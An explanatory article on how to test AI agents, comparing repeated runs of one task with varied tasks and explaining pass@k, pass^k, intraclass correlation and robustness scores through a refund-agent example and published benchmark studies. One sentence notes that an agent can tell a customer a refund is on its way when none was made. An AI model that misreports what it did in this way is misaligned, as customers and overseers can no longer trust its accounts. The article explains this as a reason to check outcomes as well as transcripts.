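# Repeating one task or varying the tasks: how to test what an AI agent can do

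## What are the ways of testing an agent, and what is each meant to show?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as looking up records, changing files or paying out money. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, keeps its records and turns its output into actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says that testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, so a score measures their combined performance.

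A tester can give an agent the same task repeatedly, give it many different tasks, or ask it what it would do in some situation without having it do the work. Marking the results can produce a percentage in each case. These percentages are easy to confuse because they look alike, but they support different conclusions.

Most ordinary software needs only one run of each test case, because a program that adds up an invoice correctly once will do so again. An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The model usually picks its words partly at random, and some variation remains even when testers set the randomness to zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine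 countries and the European Union. Agents' tasks also tend to involve many steps, so each attempt takes time and money. A new task adds to the expense because a person has to write it and check the marking, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating tasks and adding new ones. People also use the results to judge whether an agent can do a job. A manager who sees a score of 80% on a test of refund handling wants to know whether to let the agent handle next month's customers, whose requests were not in the test.

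### One refund agent, three tests

An online shop, for example, might want an agent to handle refund requests that customers send by chat. The agent can look up a customer and an order, issue a refund, send a confirmation, or hand the case to a human. It has the shop's written refund policy: customers can return goods within 30 days of delivery, refunds go to the card used for payment, and any refund above $100 needs a human.

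Real tests come close to this. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct end state and checks the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. In one example, the customer wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and make some exchanges. For the refund agent, we can use a simpler request, in which the bottle arrived nine days ago and the customer wants the $54.04 back.

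That request is a task, meaning a piece of work with a fixed starting state (the shop's database as it stands that morning), a fixed instruction (what the customer wants) and a fixed marking rule (one refund of $54.04 to the right card, and no other change). One attempt at a task is a run, which Anthropic calls a "trial". A repeat is another run of the same task from the same starting state, so someone has to restore the database first. A variant is a task that the tester makes by changing something in another task, such as its wording, data, tools or circumstances. For example, in a variant where the bottle arrived 31 days ago instead of nine, the correct outcome is no refund.

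The line between a repeat and a variant is not always clear. When Yao and colleagues run a task again, the database and the customer's hidden instruction stay fixed, but the simulated customer may word the request differently. This is still a repeat, because the task specifies what the customer wants but not how they phrase it. A tester who scripted every customer message would be repeating a more narrowly defined task.

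Test results also depend heavily on the marking rule. An agent can say that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund, which is why Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. Checking only the database can miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. Anthropic's sketch of a refund task has more checks, including that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and showed some empathy. Marking rules can also be wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which uses a version of τ-bench, acknowledges that later audits found faults in its tasks and marking.

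Suppose the shop can mark fifty results. It could run the water-bottle request fifty times, resetting the database each time. It could write fifty different requests (a cracked lamp, a parcel that never came, a $340 coat, a customer who wants to return half an order) and run each one once. Or it could ask the agent fifty hypothetical questions, such as "What would you do if a customer asked for a refund on day 31?", and mark the written answers against the policy. In answering a hypothetical question, the agent says what it would do in a described situation but doesn't act.

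Suppose the agent scores 40 out of 50 on each test. The fifty repeats suggest that it gets this one refund right about four times in five, but they give no direct evidence of how it handles cracked lamps. The fifty requests show that it completed 40 varied tasks, but leave open whether it would complete the same 40 tomorrow. The fifty questions show that most of its answers match the policy, but the agent issued no refunds in that test.

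### Two choices, four combinations

The three tests mix up two separate choices. One is whether to use the same task or different tasks, and the other is whether the agent does the work or describes it. Together, these choices give four combinations, one of which the shop did not think of.

| | The agent does the work | The agent describes what it would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Same task each time** | The water-bottle refund, run 50 times: how often does this refund come out right? | One question about the water bottle, asked 50 times: does the answer stay the same? |
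| **Different tasks** | 50 different requests, run once each: how much of this kind of work comes out right? | 50 different questions, asked once each: how much of the policy can the agent apply in words? |

The table is most useful when results disagree. Suppose the agent gets 48 of the 50 questions right but only 30 of the 50 water-bottle runs. It may be better at describing than at acting, or the water bottle may be an unusually awkward case. These scores can't show which explanation is right, because the tests differ both in whether the agent describes or acts and in whether the task varies. To compare describing with doing, a tester would write 50 requests, turn each one into a question, and compare the two scores across a single row of the table.

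Asking an agent only to describe what it would do leaves much of the task untested. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, contrast a language model that explains how to book a flight with an agent that goes through the airline's website, fills in the forms and completes the purchase. The refund agent may state the 30-day rule correctly and still misread a delivery date, or send the money to an old card. A hypothetical question usually supplies the delivery date, which the agent has to find for itself in the shop.

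### Four conclusions a tester may want

The simplest conclusion from a test is that the agent can do the task. This is a claim about capability, which is what an agent can achieve under stated conditions, whether or not it does so every time. One successful refund for the water bottle is strong evidence of capability, since an agent with no way of issuing refunds would never produce one. But a lucky guess can pass, and so can a wrong action if the marking rule is too loose. The conditions also matter, because an agent that fails with a badly written instruction may succeed with a better one. A tester who wants to know the agent's best performance will therefore try to improve the instruction before concluding that it can't do the task.

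A shop owner probably cares more about whether the agent succeeds at the task every time. For scoring, consistency is the extent to which an agent gets the same result on repeats of one task, and only repeats can measure it directly. High consistency isn't enough for the shop owner, because an agent that fails the water-bottle refund fifty times out of fifty is also perfectly consistent.

A test can also be meant to show that an agent is competent at a kind of work, meaning that it can do the work to the required standard across the situations in which it arises. A claim of competence needs a domain, the whole set of tasks and conditions it covers. "Refunds" is too vague a domain because it leaves unclear whether the claim covers gifts, where the person who writes in never paid, customers who write in Polish, or fraud. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers call their agents generalizable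 while meaning very different ranges of work. They want each claim to have a place in a hierarchy, such as one that narrows from web tasks to travel to ticket booking.

Even when the domain is settled, fifty different requests may represent it badly. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is sensible for finding faults. But a set of past failures probably has a larger share of difficult requests than an ordinary week of refunds, so the agent's success rate on it would be a poor estimate of how the agent will normally do.

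The last conclusion is that one agent is better than another. If the shop is choosing between two agents, it doesn't need to know exactly how good either is, but it does need to mark both by the same rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be comparable, but that how strictly to standardise prompts depends on the goal, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

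"Better" can also mean two things. *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without enough evidence to tell which is better on the wider population. For the shop, that is the difference between "better on these fifty requests" and "better at refunds". An agent can also be better than another and still not be good enough to use.

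### Why one score cannot support all four

Two agents could both pass 40 of the fifty different requests but fail in different ways. One always fails the ten requests for a partial refund and always passes the rest. The other gets any request right about four times in five, whatever its type, so a rerun of the test would produce a different set of failures.

The two agents have the same score, but the shop can work around only one agent's failures. It can route partial refunds to a human and let the agent that fails on them handle the rest. The shop can't do this with the other agent, because any request might fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to average success rates in general, since they cannot distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure at the same rate.

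Fifty repeats of the water-bottle request would quickly tell these two agents apart, because the one with the weakness would pass all fifty and the other about forty. But a tester who ran only this test would never find out that an agent with a perfect score cannot handle a partial refund. Running each task once would cover more of the domain, but it would not show whether the agent would pass the same task again.

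The results of one test can support opposite verdicts. Forty successes in fifty repeats show that an agent can do the task but doesn't do it every time. Testers measure capability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the way testers combine several runs of one task changes what they are measuring, and it wants them to settle the purpose of a test before they run it. A tester who doesn't can choose the more flattering measure after seeing the results.

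### Two meanings of "reliability"

Engineers and examiners both use the word "reliability", for different things.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives one engineering definition of an agent's reliability, which is the capability to deliver the required performance over a set period and under specified conditions. It adds that the term has no standard definition and varies between industries. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (limits on the harm when it does fail). They treat all four as separate from capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) states that a 70% success rate on a task is not reliable success, because any given attempt may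 fail.

Examiners treat reliability as a property of test scores. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it as how consistent scores are across different occasions, editions of the test and raters. A safer name for this is "score reliability", meaning how far a score or ranking would stay the same if the test used other tasks, occasions or markers. Tasks, occasions and markers each contribute some of the variation in scores, and the part that comes from one source is called a variance component. Whether that variation counts as error depends on the conclusion being drawn from the scores. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for educational and psychological testing, counts differences between test forms as error when the examiner treats the tasks as a sample from a domain of similar tasks.

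An agent can be unreliable while its score is reliable, or the reverse. An agent that passes the water-bottle refund half the time, at random, is unreliable. Its score over ten thousand runs is still reliable, because it will be very close to 50% and another ten thousand runs will give nearly the same figure. If an agent always gets the same result on the same request but is tested on only five requests, its score is an unreliable estimate of how it handles refunds in general. Rerunning those five requests will reproduce the score exactly, but five other requests might give a very different one.

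Validity is how well evidence and reasoning support the conclusion someone draws from a score. The agent could score 80% on the shop's fifty hypothetical questions every morning for a month, and the shop could still have little idea how often the money reaches the right card.

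## What does running the same task many times show?

Forty successes in fifty runs of the water-bottle refund mean the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 67% to 89%. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because an agent that fails 6% of the time still has about a one in 22 chance of passing fifty runs in a row.

These figures hold only if every run starts under the same conditions and any remaining differences between runs are due to chance. Testers have to work to ensure this, and it helps to know what makes runs differ.

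### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

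A language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the chips that run large models do many additions in parallel. A provider may also send identical requests to different kinds of hardware. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the text on which it bases everything it writes afterwards. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), which tests language models at finding patients' details in medical records, reports five trials of each of three set-ups at temperature 0 with identical inputs. The scores still varied,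 and the spread was nine times as large in one set-up as in another.

With an agent, a changed token can lead to a different action. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a programming task twice at temperature 0. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the other, it looked through a whole directory, read more of the program and solved the task. For one agent they tested, lowering the temperature from the usual setting to 0 delayed the point where two runs typically diverged from the fifth token to the 56th.

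Longer tasks leave more room for a small difference to grow, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues consider τ-bench's long conversations suitable for measuring consistency. *ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that tests the screens in cars, reports the same pattern in six scenarios run five times each. Scenarios that needed one to three steps came out the same every time, while those that needed more than seven did not.

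Some of the variation comes from outside the agent. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 but the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer's wording varies. Tools can also respond slowly or fail. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted any answer that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow web service could lower an agent's score.

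The marking can also vary if another language model does it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, measured this separately. It reran two agents in full, and their success rates had standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. When it repeated only the marking of recorded runs, using other set-ups of the same two models, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Some of an agent's apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the marking.

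Testers can remove much of this variation by tightly controlling the environment. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock, fixes every random element in its tasks and runs models at temperature 0. In 86.6% of its 733 model-task pairs, every repeated run gave the same result, whether success or failure. The remaining variation came mainly from a few tasks with tight time limits.

### What makes a run a true repeat

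τ-bench's rules allow a customer to return a delivered order only once, so unless someone resets the shop's database, the second run begins with a return already on the order. The correct outcome can also change with the date. If the bottle arrived nine days before the first run and the agent can see the real date, a run 22 days later falls on day 31, and the agent should not give a refund.

The agent must also start without any memory of earlier runs. If the scaffold saves notes about customers, the agent may read about its first attempt during its second. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building a new sandbox, an isolated computing environment, for each run. *MM-ToolSandBox* restarts the environment, the simulated user and the agent together.

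The model has to stay the same too. Providers can replace a model behind an unchanged product name, so *ContractBench* records the exact model version. The computers that run the test can matter just as much. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points in success rate between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A tester who moved to a smaller server halfway through fifty runs would be combining results from two different tests.

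The task must also have only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues found that if they didn't specify the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and the database would end up in a different state. They rewrote each instruction until they could find no such gaps. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with one model and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved, since a task the model always fails may be faulty.

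### At least once, or every time

Testers measure the chance that a single run succeeds (pass@1), that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k), and that all k runs succeed (pass^k). For a test with several tasks, they calculate each measure for each task, then average it across tasks.

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. A programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a program, run the tests and use a version that passes. In customer service, a shop can't issue the same customer ten refunds and then choose which one to keep. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this kind of work when they first released τ-bench in 2024.

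These measures quantify the difference between random and predictable failure. For example, one agent might have a 70% chance of success on every task, while another might always solve the same 70% of tasks and always fail the rest.

| | 70% chance on every task | Always solves the same 70% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **pass@1** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **pass@8** | more than 0.99 | 0.70 |
| **pass^8** | about 0.06 | 0.70 |

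The 0.06 is 0.7 to the eighth power. Pass^8 measures the chance that an agent handles the same request correctly all eight times. It is easy to misread as the chance that the next eight customers all get the right outcome. If those customers bring different requests, picked at random from a large domain, that chance is about 6% for both agents, because each new request has a 70% chance of being one the second agent can do.

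Real agents fall between these extremes. In Yao and colleagues' original tests, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would have had a pass^8 of only 2%, so this one must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

The pattern persists in models newer than GPT-4o. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the Claude Code scaffold, three times on a set of planning and optimisation problems. On the 34 hard tasks, the agent succeeded in 13.7% of runs. It solved 11 of the tasks at least once, but only one all three times. In Ye and colleagues' tests of 14 models, tools that sometimes returned errors had little effect on how often agents completed a task at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but cut how often they completed it all three times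 (pass^3) by up to 24 percentage points.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

The shop never sees the agent's true chance of success, only c successes in n runs. To estimate pass^k, it can ask what fraction of all the possible sets of k runs contain nothing but successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from all n, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes. The corresponding estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where the fraction is the share of k-run sets that contain only failures.

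Suppose the water-bottle refund succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut of raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8%.

The answers differ because the shortcut treats 0.8 as the agent's exact chance, when it is only an estimate from ten runs. Raising it to the eighth power magnifies any error, and an overestimate changes the result more than an equal underestimate. If the agent's true chance is 0.8, its true pass^8 is 16.8%. But if the shop repeated the ten-run test many times and used the shortcut each time, its answers would average about 29%. The formula's estimates would average 16.8%, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate. The shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained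 on Code* (2021) reports.

An unbiased estimate can still be nearly useless in a single test. If the true chance of success is 0.8, ten runs will give a pass^8 estimate of 100% about one time in nine, when every run succeeds. The estimate will be 20% after nine successes, 2.2% after eight, and zero after seven or fewer, which happens about a third of the time. Of these, perhaps only 20% is close to the true value of 16.8%. So n should be well above k. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the estimate is 15.6%, and one success more or less would barely change it.

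Many tests nevertheless use three runs to estimate pass^3. Each task then scores 1 if all three runs succeed and 0 otherwise. An average over 300 tasks, as in *Claw-Eval*, can still be fairly stable, but a shop can't use it to tell which of those tasks are safe to hand over to an agent.

### How far scores move between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues carried out one of the largest studies of repeated runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

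The score for the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten attempts, depending on the combination. It also varied at temperature 0. For one agent, setting the temperature to 0 cut the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who does this to get steadier results may be measuring a worse agent.

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was much larger. The model DeepSWE-preview, running in the scaffold used to train it, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) but 15.5% in all five (pass^5), a gap of 37.4 points. Its pass@1 was 34.4%. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest such gap, but its results section gives that number as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which fits the data better.

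These swings matter when comparing agents because developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of the full set per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs, while a single run may be enough to detect a 10-point difference. These numbers apply only to differences on the same 500 tasks, not to programming in general.

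### Looking for the causes

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing, on a set of everyday tasks called OSWorld. One agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten, so the result depended on the run for roughly four tasks in ten. They name three causes of this inconsistency, which they tried to remove one by one: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and the agent's habit of choosing a different plan each time.

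Reducing randomness in three smaller models had mixed effects. With temperature set to 0 and software that made the arithmetic repeatable, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models had a lower pass^3 than pass@1, so their repeated runs still differed. Small changes on the screen may explain part of the remaining variation. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

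Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote each instruction to spell out what the marking program would check, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. Kimi 2.5 improved by less than three points. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from instructions that didn't match the marking rules. If a customer writes only "I'd like to return the bottle", an agent might reasonably refund the card in one run and ask about an exchange in the next. Real customers can't consult the marking program before writing, so a shop probably won't get all of this improvement, and it might do better with an agent that asks customers what they want.

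Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used the agent's earlier runs to write a plan for each task, which they gave the agent for its next runs. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for the GPT-5 agent and fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude. These runs don't repeat the original test, because the agent has information from earlier attempts. The researchers conclude that changes in the agent's plan from run to run are an important cause of failure. The GPT-5 result supports that, and the Claude result suggests that a fixed plan helps only if it is a good one.

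### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent runs

When a test repeats several tasks, some of the variation in the results comes from differences between the tasks and some from differences between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share that lies between tasks:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The ICC is 0 for the agent with a 70% chance on every task, because its chance of success doesn't depend on the task. The agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks has an ICC of 1, because the task alone determines whether it succeeds.

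Mustahsan and colleagues measured this on two sets of questions, GAIA and FRAMES, running each question 64 times. GAIA questions have three levels of difficulty and require reasoning and tool use. The 50 questions taken from FRAMES require an agent to combine facts from several documents. Both models in the table could search the web.

| | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: ICC |
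|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA Level 1** | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| **GAIA Level 2** | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| **GAIA Level 3** | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| **FRAMES** | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

The ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's two easier levels and after about 32 on Level 3. Stopping early makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With only two runs per question, GPT-4o's ICC on Level 3 was 0.428 instead of 0.304.

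Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and say that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3. Their own figures make this doubtful, because they imply a within-question variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, where a coin flip would have 0.25. GPT-5's results on a given question therefore varied more from run to run. Its ICC is higher because it usually solved some questions and usually failed others, whereas GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its results varied little between questions or between runs. An ICC is hard to interpret without the success rate and the within-task variance.

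### What repeats leave open

Repeating one request gives no direct evidence about others, and repeating several only partly solves the problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which deals with tests of code-writing models, gives the variance of an average score over N tasks with R runs each:

(between-task variance + within-task variance / R) / N

More runs per task reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation within each task. If the shop ran five requests ten times each and the ICC was 0.6, its fifty results would give about as much evidence about refunds in general as running eight different requests once each. This estimate assumes that the five requests are a random sample of the refund requests the shop receives.

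An agent can also be consistently wrong. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency by how similar an agent's outputs are, whether or not they are correct. An agent that has memorised the answer to a published task may pass every repeat without being able to do similar tasks.

Pass^k counts wrong refunds as failures, but only for requests in the test. An agent might read the shop's 30-day refund limit as 30 working days, which is about six weeks, and approve every refund requested on day 35. The water bottle came back after nine days, so that agent could process that return correctly fifty times out of fifty.

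## What does changing the task show?

What a variant can show depends on what the tester changes in the task. If the tester moves the water bottle's delivery date so that the customer writes on day 35, a single run can reveal that an agent reads the 30-day limit as 30 working days. Rewording the original message fifty times would not reveal this mistake.

### From a new wording to a new kind of work

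| Change | Example for the refund agent | What a fall in score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewording** | "I'd like to return my water bottle" becomes "hi, refund for the water bottle pls" | The agent depends on how customers phrase things |
| **Changed format or tool fault** | The database gives the delivery date as "May 3" instead of "2026-05-03", or the refund tool times out | The agent depends on the layout of the data, or can't recover from errors |
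| **Changed facts or numbers** | The bottle arrived 31 days ago, or cost $154.04 | The agent misapplies the policy, or remembers the original answer |
| **New task of the same kind** | A cracked lamp, or a parcel that never came | The agent can handle only some kinds of refund |
| **New kind of work** | Ordering stock from a supplier | The agent's competence stops at refunds |

Rewording the task or changing its date format should not change the correct outcome, so the tester can keep the same marking rule. But an agent that had only learned to pay out $54.04 would pass all these variants. Changing a fact can change the correct outcome. If the bottle had cost $154.04, for example, the agent should send the case to a human. The tester then has to write a new marking rule, but the new task is a much better test of whether the agent applies the policy.

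Larger changes are harder to interpret. If the agent completes 80% of refund requests and 60% of stock orders, it may be worse at ordering stock, or the stock orders may be harder. The size of a change also depends on what the agent has seen before. Zhang and colleagues want a generalizable agent to perform well on work that was missing from its fine-tuning data, the examples that developers use to adapt a model to a particular job. An agent fine-tuned only to book flights on Delta's website should also be able to book on Frontier's, where the prices and seat selection work differently. Switching to Frontier's site would hardly be a change for an agent fine-tuned on both.

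The tester also has to compare any fall with the ordinary variation between repeats. An agent with an 80% chance of success may pass the original request and fail the reworded one even if the wording made no difference. Raj and colleagues therefore compare the agent's actions between runs of the original, between runs of the variant, and between the original and the variant. If the actions differ more between the two versions than between runs of the same version, the change probably had an effect. The method requires at least two runs of each version.

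### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on both repeated and varied tasks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 GAIA questions and worked on τ-bench's airline tasks, in which customers want to book, change or cancel flights. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

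They ran each task five times unchanged, with the temperature at 0 where the provider allowed it. Then they changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. One program made tool calls fail at random, and another renamed fields and reformatted dates and times.

For the repeats, they calculated outcome consistency:

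outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three in five give 0.04.

For each kind of change, they calculated a robustness ratio:

robustness = accuracy under the change / baseline accuracy, capped at 1

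If the refund agent completes 80% of the original requests and 72% of the reworded ones, its ratio for rewording is 0.90. If it completes 84% of the reworded ones, the cap brings the ratio down from 1.05 to 1.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, gives each agent's scores averaged over the two benchmarks. Across the 15 agents, the scores are as follows.

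| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome consistency on repeats** | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| **Robustness to tool faults** | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| **Robustness to changed formats** | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Robustness to rewording** | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Rewording the task reduced accuracy the most, by about a seventh of the baseline for the average agent. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but have trouble with changes in phrasing. For several models, rewording had a larger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest that an airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions, which limits the harm of a misunderstanding, while an agent searching the web in GAIA may start in the wrong direction and make further mistakes.

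The high scores for tool faults may partly reflect an easy test. The fault program selected 20% of tool calls for failure but, according to the code outlined in the paper, then retried each of these calls itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent would therefore face an error in only about 2% of calls. In the tests of 14 models described earlier, tool errors made some agents much less consistent, so the high scores here are weak evidence that agents can handle tool faults reliably.

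When the agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but take them in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers think this is because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

The study's best-known claim is that accuracy rose steadily over two years of new models, but reliability improved only slightly. The study calculates overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

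Two of the dashboard's pages, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a comparison of two generations.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| **Outcome consistency** | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| **Robustness to tool faults** | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Robustness to changed formats** | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| **Robustness to rewording** | 0.872 | 1.000 |

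The accuracy and consistency figures fit three runs of each task, not the five in the paper. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for consistency, so GPT-5.2 must have had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. The newer model succeeded far more often but was unpredictable on almost as many tasks. That supports the claim about consistency, although it did much better on reworded requests.

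The broader claim depends on how the reliability score works, which is one reason for caution. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency on that task. The least accurate agent on the dashboard gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.80, while one that gets 50.3% right scores 0.55. If a model goes from always failing a task to passing it half the time, it has become more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

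The score also has less room to rise than accuracy does. Eight of the 15 agents already have a rounded ratio of 1.00 for tool faults. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, so reliability will look flatter on a chart even if both have improved. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate.

Predictability depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. To score predictability, they take the squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result on each task (1 for success, 0 for failure), then subtract the average from 1. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.67 with GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's, though it would be no better at telling which tasks it was likely to fail. The two models' actual scores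 are 0.69 and 0.84.

The number of runs per task also affects the outcome consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0. With five runs per task it will average 0.20, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. With three runs it will average 0.33. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The current scores also can't be compared with those in the first version of the paper, which used a faulty formula. It gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so succeeding in four out of five attempts counted the same as succeeding in three. Several readers noticed the error, and the researchers corrected it.

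After a change, an agent could fail five tasks that it used to pass, pass five others that it used to fail, and still have a robustness ratio of 1, which Princeton University's *Methodology* page takes to mean that the change did no harm. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it downward. If a change makes no real difference, chance will push accuracy up about as often as down, but the cap discards the gains, so the average ratio will be slightly below 1.

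Rabanser and colleagues answer a more basic objection, that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that. Results on the dashboard support them. Two agents there get about 50% of tasks right, but one has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and the other 0.67. The less consistent agent loses only 4% of its accuracy when the wording changes, while the other loses 13%. A tester could not have learned from accuracy or repeats which agent handles rewording better.

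The study also covers only two kinds of work, with one scaffold for each, and results on one may not carry over to the other. On Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's combined score for consistency in results, actions and costs is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

### When the surroundings matter more than the wording

Raj and colleagues found the opposite pattern in tests of software repair, data processing and tool use. Their agents coped with reworded instructions but broke down when the structure of the task changed.

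Rabanser and colleagues mostly altered how the data looked, for example by writing 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. Raj and colleagues made some similarly small changes, such as reordering columns, but other changes gave the agent extra work. In one variant, the instruction no longer described the software fault, so the agent had to fetch the description from a simulated issue tracker. In another, the list of available tools included decoys.

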